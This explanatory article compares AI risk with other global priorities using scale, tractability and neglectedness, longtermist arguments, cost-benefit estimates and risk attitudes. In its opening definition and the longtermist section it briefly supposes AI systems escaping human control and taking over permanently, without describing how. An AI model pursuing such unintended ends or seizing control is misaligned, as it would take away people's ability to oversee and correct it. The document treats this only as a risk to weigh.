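# AI Risk Compared with Other Global Priorities

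## What it means to rank AI against other causes

Cause prioritisation is the practice of comparing broad problems, such as AI risk, global health or animal welfare, to decide which should get the next share of money or effort. The right answer can differ between people who agree on every fact, because they have different resources to allocate. A donor's contribution is usually small compared with what others already spend. A ministry has a budget big enough to change how well funded a field is, and it can also write rules. A graduate has one career and a particular set of skills.

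AI risk is the chance of catastrophe from advanced AI. It covers loss of control, where AI systems pursue ends nobody intended and people cannot stop them; misuse, such as using AI to build a weapon; and extreme concentration of power, where a small group uses AI to take over and stay in charge. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, published by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, explains that this worry joined older ones such as nuclear war and pandemics because AI could replace human labour in the most valuable fields, including AI research itself, and so change society much faster than industrialisation did. By late 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic were also warning about the risks, after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic drew attention to them (Perrigo, 2026, *The AI Tipping Point*). Large majorities in the US, Europe and Australia think AI is advancing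 dangerously fast, though few of them yet treat it as a top concern, according to *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (Wiblin, 2026).

### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

Most explicit rankings of causes use three factors. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving first combined them, and 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives a quantitative version.

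Scale is how much better the world would be if somebody solved the whole problem. People judge scale badly by instinct. For example, 80,000 Hours cites a study in which people were willing to pay about as much to save 2,000 birds from oil spills as to save 200,000.

Tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, is the share of the problem that doubling current effort would solve. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* gives rough values of 10–100% where progress is easy and perhaps 1% where it is slow.

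Neglectedness is how little effort the problem now receives. It matters because people tend to take the best opportunities first, which leaves worse ones for whoever comes later.

Multiplied together, the factors give the good done by one more dollar:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

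The intermediate units cancel, and the result is the marginal value of work on the problem, meaning the good done by the next dollar or worker rather than the average one. The two invented problems below show how much marginal value can differ from the size of a problem. The unit is the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which is one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death.

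| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| DALYs averted by solving all of it | 100 million | 2 million |
| Current spending | $10 billion | $10 million |
| Share solved by doubling the spending | 10% | 5% |
| DALYs averted by the doubling | 10 million | 100,000 |
| DALYs averted per extra dollar | 0.001 | 0.01 |

Problem A is fifty times larger than Problem B and twice as tractable, but it already receives a thousand times as much funding. An extra dollar therefore does ten times as much good when spent on Problem B, so a donor with $10,000 should give it to B.

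A ministry with $1 billion should not give it all to B. If returns diminish logarithmically, as 80,000 Hours thinks most likely, each doubling of a budget solves the same additional share of the problem, and B's advantage is gone by the time its budget reaches $100 million. The best split then sends about $99 million to B and about $901 million to A, even though an extra dollar initially did more good for B. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) warns that the framework can guide an individual but does not suit whole research communities or grantmakers, since a problem that an entire community abandons becomes neglected.

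For the graduate, personal fit is a fourth factor. *The Three Axes of Success* (2026), a framework for career decisions, multiplies the other three factors by it. 80,000 Hours estimates that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median performer, which is enough to outweigh many differences between causes. Fit matters much less to someone who plans to earn money and donate it.

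Comparing AI risk with malaria also requires deciding how many years of healthy life a reduction in extinction risk is worth. In 80,000 Hours' scoring table, a 1% cut in the risk of extinction earns as many points as saving a billion years of healthy life every year. The organisation calls such trade-offs extremely uncertain and says its choice of measures is not fully up to date. Every two points represent a tenfold difference, so someone who thinks the table overvalues reducing extinction risk by a factor of ten would subtract two points from AI's score. 80,000 Hours considers a gap of three points or fewer a close call. Its totals have sometimes implied that working on one problem is 10,000 times more effective than working on another, but the organisation does not believe the differences are that large.

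### Where the framework breaks down

The ministry's split depended on smooth returns. *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* (Côté and Steuwer, 2022) argues that this assumption is false for many kinds of projects. In its example, two farmers need to move a boulder that neither can lift alone. The first to arrive can't move it, and it moves only when the second joins, though both are necessary. An employer who judged the next worker by the first one's output would never hire another. Footbinding in China also had a threshold. It lasted a thousand years, then ended within a generation once a large enough minority had stopped. Bednets have smoother returns, since each extra net protects a few more people.

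Côté and Steuwer write about aid and development, but a law or treaty on AI looks much more like the boulder than like the bednets. One way to handle such cases is to credit each contributor with a chance of tipping the outcome. 80,000 Hours does something similar when it scores a 10% chance of solving everything the same as a certain 10% improvement, but this helps only if somebody can estimate how close the tipping point is. Côté and Steuwer note that the Shapley value can handle lumpy benefits in principle, by crediting each participant with their average contribution across every order in which the group could have formed. However, they concede that aid donors never have the information to use it.

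Neglectedness is often the easiest factor to estimate, and *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* observes that researchers often dismiss a problem just because others are interested in it, when what matters is the product of all three factors. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues that a neglected cause isn't necessarily a good use of extra resources, even if returns diminish in every cause. A crowded cause may have started with far better opportunities and still have better ones left. A cause can also be short of money for a good reason. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, a huge problem whose physical causes few institutes study, partly because many scientists think it is very hard to solve.

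Rankings also tend to score each cause as if work on the others did not affect it, which counts overlaps twice or misses them. AI may make it easier to design a dangerous virus, so some work on AI is also work on pandemics. Nuclear war is a large part of what makes war between great powers frightening, so 80,000 Hours merged the two causes in *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025).

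Finally, donors fund projects rather than problems, and *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* points out that a project can be highly neglected even when the problem it addresses is less so. How broadly a problem is defined also changes its score. "Malaria" scores higher than "global health" because malaria is an especially promising part of global health. The same can happen with "AI risk". 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that around 1,000 people research AI alignment and control, and that the number working directly on AI-enabled concentration of power is in the tens. On the organisation's own scale, splitting AI risk into these two parts gives the second an extra two to four points for neglectedness.

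### How bad an event has to be

Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If an event would kill all 8 billion people, cutting its probability by one percentage point saves 80 million lives in expectation. 80,000 Hours uses this figure, which excludes future generations. Very large outcomes dominate these sums, so the choice of which outcomes to count can decide how causes rank.

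A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity. Studies set different thresholds, but a common one is 10% of the population within five years, or about 800 million people today. Covid-19, which most likely killed over 20 million, falls far short. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The second half of that definition matters for AI, because a dictatorship that could never end would qualify even if it killed few people.

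How dangers rank can depend on how severe an event must be to count. 80,000 Hours judges that over the next century a pandemic with more than 100 million deaths is about as likely as large-scale nuclear war or warming above 6°C. If only events that could kill 90% of people count, engineered pandemics rank first, because the organisation thinks they could do this, whereas most of the Earth would stay habitable even at 6°C.

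How much worse it is for a catastrophe to kill everyone rather than nearly everyone depends on one's moral view. 80,000 Hours compares a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, after which civilisation recovers, with one that kills 100%. For someone who counts only the present generation, the second war is about 1% worse. For a longtermist, who holds that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, it is vastly worse because it also prevents all later generations from existing.

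### How 80,000 Hours came to put AI first

80,000 Hours is a useful case because it followed this reasoning for more than fifteen years and published its changes of mind. In 2009 its founders were struck by global poverty. Someone on the US poverty line is about 20 times richer than the world's poorest 800 million people, so money should go about 20 times as far when spent on helping those people. Choosing the best health programmes might add another factor of five, for a hundredfold gain over social work in a rich country.

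Looking for a bigger problem, 80,000 Hours turned to factory farming, where it put the toll at around a trillion animals a year and the funding at a thousandth of what global health gets. It then considered future generations, who cannot vote or buy anything, and the risks that could stop them from existing. At this stage it ranked engineered pandemics above climate change, because climate change was better funded and less likely to end civilisation. It first wrote about catastrophic pandemics in 2014.

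80,000 Hours ranked AI first among its focus areas in 2016, the year a neural network mastered the board game Go much sooner than expected. The organisation reasoned that machines smarter than people would be like a new intelligent species arriving. *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, from Effective Altruism Concepts, records that AI scored that year as over a thousand times more promising than health in developing countries, the lowest-scoring of the organisation's ten areas.

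In April 2025, 80,000 Hours went further and shifted its proactive work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can compete with humans on almost all cognitive tasks. Its *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) gives three reasons: AGI could plausibly arrive within a decade, there is still time to influence it before laws and norms become fixed, and the organisation is well placed to steer people into the work. It called the shift "taking a bet" and admitted that other causes would become more neglected as a result. Until January 2026 it wrote of AGI by 2030. It now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive in 2030–2035 than before 2030, but gives each period a probability of less than 50%.

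By September 2026, 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* ranked loss of control first among its core problems, followed by extreme power concentration, engineered pandemics and war between great powers. Factory farming and global health ranked lower, and climate change came last. The organisation regards the top three as nearly tied.

The 80,000 Hours list comes from people who have thought about the question for a long time and have changed their minds several times when an argument persuaded them. But since 2025 they have stopped actively investigating problems unrelated to AI, so the lower half of the list is based on older research. 80,000 Hours says its ranking assumes that AGI will be transformative and may come soon, that catastrophic risks deserve special priority because of their scale, that future generations matter, and that it is acceptable to back work with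 a very uncertain payoff. Without these assumptions, it says, AI would stand out less and factory farming and global health would rise. If animals did not count either, global health might come first. Someone who disregarded only future generations and animals, and still expected AGI as soon as 2030, would plausibly keep AI and biological risks on top.

80,000 Hours ranks AI first but does not want everyone to work on it. Each additional person who works on a cause adds less than the last, and a great opportunity in a lower-ranked cause can do more good than a mediocre one in AI. Writing for the organisation in November 2026, Wiblin recommends that people who cannot change careers put public pressure on governments.

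Each move also took 80,000 Hours further from outcomes that anyone can measure. Researchers can test a vaccine in trials, and campaigners against cages can count the hens affected. The organisation concedes that progress is much harder to judge with AI.

Ranking AI against other causes requires several kinds of evidence. Estimates of scale depend partly on moral arguments about whose welfare counts. Forecasts, historical records and physical models help estimate how likely a catastrophe is and how many people it would kill. Trials measure tractability directly, though mostly in global health, and researchers use cost-effectiveness models to try to express all these considerations in one unit. Government assessments and opinion surveys record what officials and the public worry about, which is better evidence of how neglected a problem is than of how dangerous it is.

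## Arguments for putting AI first, with and without future generations

80,000 Hours says its ranking depends partly on counting future generations. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the reasoning in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), which concluded that anyone who cares equally about all generations should put reducing existential risk above everything else. In *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill compare such work with malaria bednets, which save a life for around $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100, and ask whether anything done for the far future can beat that rate.

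### The longtermist argument

The argument has five premises.

1. Future lives count as much as present ones, and it is better if more good lives are lived. People with a person-affecting view, who think an act is better only if it is better for someone who exists or will exist anyway, reject this.
2. The future is likely to be very large. If humanity lasts a million years, as mammal species typically do, with 10 billion people per century, 10^14 (100 trillion) people are still to come. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate is 10^24, because people might settle space or create conscious digital minds.
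3. Some actions have effects that last. The effects of most actions fade or become unpredictable, but a few change which "persistent state" the world ends up in, meaning one that it would stay in for an extremely long time. Extinction is the clearest example.
4. People can change the odds at a reasonable cost.
5. Expected value is the right way to compare options, even when the chance of making a difference is tiny. With 10^14 lives to come, cutting extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a million lives.

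None of this singles out AI. Greaves and MacAskill's estimates for different kinds of work are more useful for that. The table gives the expected number of lives saved per $100 under three assumptions about how many future lives there will be.

| | 10^24 lives | 10^18 lives | 10^14 lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
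| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets, counting near-term benefits only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

Only AI beats bednets in every column, but that result depends on further premises. One is that AI has a real chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Greaves and MacAskill assume a 0.1% chance this century, well below the 1–10% that experts tended to give. Another is that the outcome would last. Greaves and MacAskill argue that it could, since a superintelligent AI, or a dictator who handed power to one, might stay in control for as long as civilisation exists.

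The outcome must also be much worse than the alternative, which is less obvious for an AI takeover than for an asteroid strike. An AI that took over might settle the galaxy and fill it with other AIs whose welfare matters. The loss would then depend on how well those AIs lived.

Finally, the case for putting AI first requires that extra money helps, and helps more now than later. Greaves and MacAskill assume that $1 billion would prevent 1% of AI catastrophes, but admit there is no hard quantitative evidence for this. In the 10^14 column, AI work would still match bednets if the true figure were 4,000 times smaller. Greaves and MacAskill also point out that a society could invest its money and spend it on the far future later, so the case for funding AI work today is stronger if dangerous systems are coming soon.

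Some longtermists accept most of this and still disagree with Bostrom's conclusion. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* argues that the conclusion holds only if nearly all possible futures are either very good or very bad. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from the same research group, argues that many actions could improve the long-run future without reducing existential risk. People are also not always obliged to do what would be best. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen rejects the principle that high enough stakes make other moral considerations, such as the freedom to favour one's own projects, insignificant.

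### Why the danger has to be temporary

The estimates above assume that if humanity survives this century, it probably has a long future. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that this assumption is hard to reconcile with the belief that existential risk is high.

Thorstad starts with a simple model in which every century has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then:

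v × (1 − r) ÷ r

If r, the risk of extinction in each century, is 20%, the future is worth four centuries. Removing all of this century's risk, while leaving later centuries as dangerous as before, raises that to five. If r is 0.1%, removing this century's risk raises the value from 999 centuries to 1,000. The gain is one century in both cases because two effects cancel out: when risk is higher, there is more to remove, but something else is also more likely to kill everyone soon afterwards. A 10% cut in this century's risk is therefore worth a tenth of a century.

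If the work cuts this century's risk by a fixed number of percentage points, it is worth less when r is higher. A one-point cut is worth half a century when r is 2%, but a twentieth of a century when r is 20%. Higher risk also lowers the work's value if life keeps improving. If the value of a century grows with the square of the number of centuries from now, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 4.5 of today's centuries when r is 20% and nearly 50,000 when r is 0.2%. Without that growth, even cutting risk by 10% in every century is worth just five-ninths of a century when r is 20%.

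This model greatly reduces the value of AI work on Greaves and MacAskill's figures. They assume that $1 billion lowers existential risk by 0.001 percentage points. If total risk is 20% in every century and each century holds 10 billion lives, that reduction is worth 500,000 lives, or 0.05 lives per $100. AI work is then twice as cost-effective as bednets, compared with 40 trillion times on their main estimate. If AI risk is 10% and $1 billion still prevents 1% of it, AI work is 200 times as cost-effective. Thorstad's objection therefore removes the astronomical numbers, but AI work can still beat bednets if money reduces the risk as effectively as Greaves and MacAskill assume. Thorstad accepts that reducing existential risk may be quite valuable. According to a summary of his *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, he argues more broadly that leading models leave out important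 parameters and so inflate that value by many orders of magnitude.

The estimates are astronomical again if the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan called such a period the "time of perils", in which a new technological civilisation either learns to limit what it can do to itself or destroys itself. The next table shows what a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth, in centuries of human life, assuming a risk of 20% per century during the dangerous period.

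| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The dangerous period has to be short, and the risk afterwards has to be extremely low. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. It makes sense for the first to spend heavily on surviving, but the second is so unlikely to survive that they would do better to enjoy the time left.

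One suggested reason why risk would fall so far is that humanity will become wiser and more united. Thorstad replies that several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so a world government would have at most about twenty times as much reason as they do to reduce the risk, which is far too small a change to explain the fall. Leopold Aschenbrenner uses an economic growth model to argue in more detail that as societies get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety until the risk is close to zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments, but objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas AI and engineered pathogens become more dangerous as technology advances, and safety technology can itself be dangerous. He also objects that the model assumes societies allocate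 resources optimally, which they rarely do with global public goods.

Settling other planets would reduce the risk from asteroids, but natural risks are a tiny part of the total risk. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop a superintelligent machine in control of Earth.

AI itself could end the dangerous period, a possibility Thorstad mentions in a footnote but doesn't try to answer. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, writes that superintelligence with the right goals could help countries avoid war and counter new bioweapons. If so, getting AI right might reduce every later danger, whereas preventing one pandemic does little about the next. In Thorstad's model, if the dangerous period ended within this century and risk then fell to 0.01% per century, cutting this century's risk by 10% would be worth 200 centuries.

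That would require an arrangement that lasts around 10,000 centuries on average, and it's hard to see how anyone could be confident it would last that long. A single power strong enough to suppress every threat could also become the permanent dictatorship that people fear from AI.

Still, the argument can work without confidence that humanity will last. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that it would be overconfident to be nearly sure that humanity will not. If there is a 10% chance that the danger lasts two centuries and risk then falls to 0.01%, cutting extinction risk by 10% this century is still worth at least 16 centuries. The reply also cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who suggests that a common assumption of 0.1% extinction risk per year is at least ten times too high. A lower constant risk makes the future more valuable, but accepting it means giving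 up the belief that existential risk is high.

### Counting only people alive now

A government can act without settling any of this. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley think governments should not rely on the longtermist argument at all, because taken seriously it would justify higher taxes and cuts to pensions and medical care in return for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would not accept. They instead apply the cost-benefit test that US agencies already use in areas such as transport safety.

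They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risks over the next century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the combined risk is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17%. Spread evenly over the century, that is 1.85% per decade. Since the world will have fewer than 9 billion people until 2035, the average American has roughly a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe over the decade, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

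The AI figure may be too high for this purpose. Ord's 10% is the chance of an existential catastrophe, which need not kill most people, but Shulman and Thornley treat all of it as the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion.

Their programme includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, early detection of new pathogens, nuclear arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. The items they list total about $320 billion, including up to $10 billion for AI.

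To put a price on the benefit, they use the value of a statistical life, which agencies work out from how much people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk of death. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 is $11.8 million, and Shulman and Thornley take the bottom of its range, about $7 million. They assume that the programme cuts the risk of catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points, which lowers each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 points:

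0.055% × 330 million Americans = 181,500 lives

181,500 lives × $7 million = $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07^10 = $646 billion

The programme still passes in the last line, which discounts the benefit at 7% a year for ten years, as though the government paid everything at the start and got nothing until the end. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, and that share alone is worth $517 billion.

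The number that matters most here is the 0.1 points, and it is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit the current evidence, and they claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. Changing that probability gives the following:

| Chance that the programme prevents a catastrophe | Benefit to all Americans | Benefit to Americans alive today |
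|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $65 billion | $52 billion |
| 1 in 2,000 | $323 billion | $259 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $646 billion | $517 billion |
| 1 in 200 | $3.2 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The $400 billion programme breaks even if it has about a 1 in 1,600 chance of preventing a catastrophe, or 1 in 1,300 if only living Americans count. Shulman and Thornley's best guess is 1 in 200. To break even at 1 in 1,600, the programme would have to remove about a thirtieth of the 1.85% risk, which seems achievable. If the true risk were ten times lower, the programme would have to remove a third of it, which is much harder to believe. Spending $10 billion on the AI work alone breaks even if it has a 1 in 65,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe.

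Jones (2025), an economist, reaches a similar conclusion about AI alone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* Jones notes that the US in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a Covid mortality risk of roughly 0.3%, and that many experts think the catastrophic risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. In most of the scenarios Jones models, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on AI risk is justified even if future generations are given no weight. For the US that is about $300 billion a year, far more than Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion for a decade. But Jones's result also depends on how effective the spending is.

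### How far this case goes

A cost-benefit test shows only whether a programme is worth more than it costs, so passing one doesn't put a cause first. A donor who cares equally about everyone alive would ask what else the money could do. Worldwide, a 0.1-point cut in the chance of 5 billion deaths saves 5 million lives in expectation. At $400 billion, that is $80,000 per life, twenty times the price of saving a life with bednets. To match bednets, the whole programme would have to remove two percentage points of risk, more than the total of 1.85 points. The AI part, at $10 billion, would have to remove only 0.05 points, or about a twentieth of the AI risk in Shulman and Thornley's figures. So AI might come first for this donor even without future generations, but only if $10 billion can reduce the risk by that much.

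The cost-benefit case also justifies spending only up to some level. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a measure that would cost $1 trillion and cut risk by 0.1 percentage points. It fails a cost-benefit test for the US alone, though a group of countries could justify sharing the cost. Measures also reduce each other's benefits. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts spreading and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Halving either chance cuts the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, but halving the other one afterwards cuts it by only 0.25.

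Shulman and Thornley see this limit as an advantage. They think the cheap measures would achieve most of what a longtermist government could, at a price voters would accept. The two approaches still differ in places. Ord thinks a full-scale nuclear war is fifty times more likely than one that ends humanity's prospects, so a government that counts only present lives would give nuclear war a higher priority than a longtermist would. It would also have little reason to build refuges where a few survivors could restart civilisation, unless citizens were willing to pay for them out of concern for the future. A contribution of $5 from each American would raise $1.65 billion a year.

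### The cost of delay

People alive today could also gain a lot from advanced AI, and some might die because it was slowed down. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that superintelligence might cure. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

In Bostrom's simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or x is below 97%. If superintelligence added just 20 years, the threshold would be 33%. These are thresholds for raising average life expectancy, and Bostrom then considers when to launch,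 since waiting can make AI safer.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best delay before launch varies enormously with the assumptions. If the risk starts at 20% and safety work reduces it by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. If it starts at 50% instead, the best delay is over nine years. If it starts at 50% and falls by only 1% a year, launching immediately is best, but discounting future years of life at 3% makes the best delay 29 years. In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best plan is often to move quickly until the technology is ready and then pause for some months or a few years, when researchers can test the actual system.

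The basic model probably exaggerates the harm of a short delay. It gives everyone a constant 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, but with 170,000 deaths a day among 8 billion people, the actual average is less than 1 in 100. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, one reader objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely ordinary medical research is to extend lives in the next few decades. Another reran the model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations, and found that this greatly changed the results. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma*, an earlier model by Jones, finds that if the economy can grow without advanced AI, there is less reason to accept a high risk from it. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, who is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, calls the case for acceleration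 abhorrent in present circumstances.

Bostrom's argument is a serious objection to a permanent ban on advanced AI, at least for someone who counts only living people, but a much weaker objection to funding safety research. In his model, if the risk starts at 50%, speeding up safety progress from 10% to 50% a year shortens the best delay from over nine years to about four, so people who want the benefits soon also have reason to fund safety research. The model leaves out future generations, and Bostrom found in earlier work that counting them could justify very long delays if those delays reduced existential risk.

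## Moral views that change the ranking

Two donors can agree on every figure so far and still fund different causes because they disagree on moral questions. Whether future generations count is only one of these questions.

### Whose welfare counts, and how much

Total utilitarians think the best outcome has the largest sum of wellbeing, and that a happy life adds to that sum no matter who lives it or when. Under the longtermist argument, this view ranks AI risk first, far above bednets. The best-known objection is that the view also ranks an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living above a smaller one that flourishes. Defenders answer that the alternatives are no better. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) calls the objections to several of these alternatives devastating.

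On a person-affecting view, people who are never born lose nothing, so bednets rank higher and preventing extinction ranks lower, though AI work may still be competitive because of its benefits to people alive now. The view is harder to defend for people who will exist later. Suppose a climate policy makes life miserable in 2200 but also changes who has children with whom, so that none of the people alive then would otherwise have existed. The policy is worse for nobody, yet it seems clearly wrong. Farmed animals raise the same problem, since most of the hens a cage-free campaign would help have not hatched, and the campaign may change which ones do. Some people therefore add that creating a miserable life is bad even though creating a happy one isn't good, which raises factory farming's rank again.

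Others hold that a benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is. This favours global health over AI, but perhaps by less than one would expect. Suppose a donor gives five times the usual weight to saving anyone among the world's poorest 800 million people. On Shulman and Thornley's figures, the risk reduction that $10 billion of AI work must achieve to match bednets would then rise from 0.05 to about 0.18 percentage points. The increase is less than fivefold because an AI catastrophe would kill the poorest people too. This view also leaves the longtermist argument intact, since, as Wilkinson notes, it sets no limit on the value that future people could add.

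Contractualists depart further from utilitarianism, because they compare individuals' claims one at a time instead of adding them up. On this view, someone at serious risk of malaria has a stronger claim to help than anyone whose chance of dying in a catastrophe would fall by a tiny fraction. The think tank Rethink Priorities argues that contractualism favours helping the global poor over existential-risk projects. One objection is that a government that never added up small risks would neglect measures that save millions.

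Duties of justice depend on who caused the harm. Rich countries emitted much of the carbon dioxide now in the atmosphere, and some of them ruled colonies, so they may owe poorer countries help with climate change and poverty even if the money would do more good elsewhere. AI risk ranks lower on this view because an AI catastrophe has no victims to compensate yet. But the duty to compensate falls on whoever caused the harm, which may be a government rather than a private donor, and Rethink Priorities argues that contractualism doesn't require putting redress ahead of helping badly off strangers. Justice can also support AI regulation, since companies that build dangerous systems expose people to risks they never agreed to.

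Some people think preventing suffering matters far more than adding happiness. They would rank factory farming near the top, along with AI work that reduces the chance of a permanent dictatorship or a future full of suffering digital minds. Preventing human extinction matters less to them, because a longer future could contain more suffering. Taken strictly, this view implies that a painless end to all life would be an improvement, which many people regard as a reason to reject it.

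### Three attitudes to risk

People who agree about what is good can still disagree about how to weigh risk. Suppose a donor can fund either a clinic or repairs to a dam. The clinic would save ten patients who would otherwise certainly die. The dam has a 2% chance of bursting and killing all 1,000 people in the town below, and repairs would cut that chance to 1%. Each option saves ten lives in expectation.

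A donor who is averse to the worst outcomes gives extra weight to the chance that the dam bursts. *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* (2023) illustrates the philosopher Lara Buchak's formula for this by squaring the probability of doing better than the worst case. The town's 98% chance of survival then gets a weight of 96.04%, and the 99% chance after repairs gets 98.01%. By this measure, the repairs are worth 19.7 lives, compared with the clinic's ten.

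A donor who is averse to making no difference applies the same formula to the lives their own money saves. The repairs have a 1% chance of saving the town. The formula squares that chance to 0.01%, which makes the repairs worth 0.1 lives.

A third donor distrusts the probabilities. The repairs might cut the risk by zero to two points, saving zero to 20 lives. If this donor gives the low end three times as much weight as the high end, the repairs are worth five lives.

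| Attitude | Clinic | Dam repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 10 | 10 |
| Averse to the worst outcomes | 10 | 19.7 |
| Averse to making no difference | 10 | 0.1 |
| Distrusts the probabilities | 10 | 5 |

AI safety work resembles the dam repairs, while bednets and cage-free campaigns are closer to the clinic. Someone averse to the worst outcomes may therefore favour AI safety, while someone averse to making no difference favours global health and animal welfare. Buchak calls projects like the dam "existential insurance" and contrasts them with "existential lottery tickets", such as colonising Mars, which increase a small chance of something wonderful. Someone averse to the worst outcomes prefers insurance to a certain benefit of equal expected value, and prefers that certain benefit to a lottery ticket. This aversion therefore raises the value of preventing an AI catastrophe and lowers the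 value of pursuing a glorious AI future.

Wanting to make a difference oneself can also leave the world worse off. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project that saves two lives but does some slight harm and a risky one that saves either four people or nobody. Exactly one of the risky projects will work. The two of them save four people in total whether both choose the safe project or both choose the risky one, but the safe choice does the harm twice and the risky choice does none. Even so, the 50% chance of personally achieving nothing puts each of them off the risky project.

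Giving extra weight to the worst outcomes can count against preventing extinction, because some futures may be worse than extinction. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, imagines a 1 in 100,000 chance of a billion very happy years for humanity and a 1 in 10 million chance of a billion miserable ones. Under Buchak's squared weights, the happy future counts as if its chance were only 1 in 10 billion, and the miserable one as if its chance were doubled to 1 in 5 million. Preventing extinction makes both futures proportionally more likely, so under these weights it looks harmful. Pettigrew expects many readers to conclude that one of the premises must be wrong, and he doesn't take a side. AI work that prevents a lasting dictatorship would avoid this problem, because it makes the miserable future less likely.

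### Duffy's study of risk aversion

Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities estimated how much these attitudes matter. She modelled twelve ways a $100 million project to reduce existential risk might turn out, without singling out AI, and counted only people living in the next 120 to 180 years. The table converts her results into rough multiples of the value of bednets, and a negative result means the project is worse than doing nothing. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point.

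| Scenario | Chance of any effect | Chance the effect is good | Basis points cut per $1 billion, if good | Neutral | Averse to the worst | Averse to no difference | Distrusts probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 55% | 0.5–5 | 0.7 | 0.1 | negative | negative |
| 2 | 20% | 55% | 1–10 | 2 | 0.3 | negative | negative |
| 3 | 90% | 55% | 0.5–5 | 5 | 0.6 | negative | 2 |
| 4 | 90% | 90% | 0.5–5 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 8 |
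| 5 | 90% | 55% | 1–10 | 10 | 1 | negative | 3 |
| 6 | 90% | 90% | 1–10 | 20 | 3 | about 0 | 20 |
| 7 | 90% | 90% | 5–15 | 40 | 6 | negative | 40 |
| 8 | 90% | 55% | 5–15 | 20 | 3 | negative | 10 |
| 9 | 20% | 55% | 50–150 | 40 | 6 | negative | negative |
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 50–150 | 400 | 60 | 20 | 400 |
| 11 | 90% | 90% | 500–1,000 | 4,000 | 500 | 500 | 3,000 |
| 12 | 20% | 55% | 500–1,000 | 300 | 50 | negative | negative |
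| Cage-free campaigns, higher welfare range | | | | 60 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Cage-free campaigns, lower welfare range | | | | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

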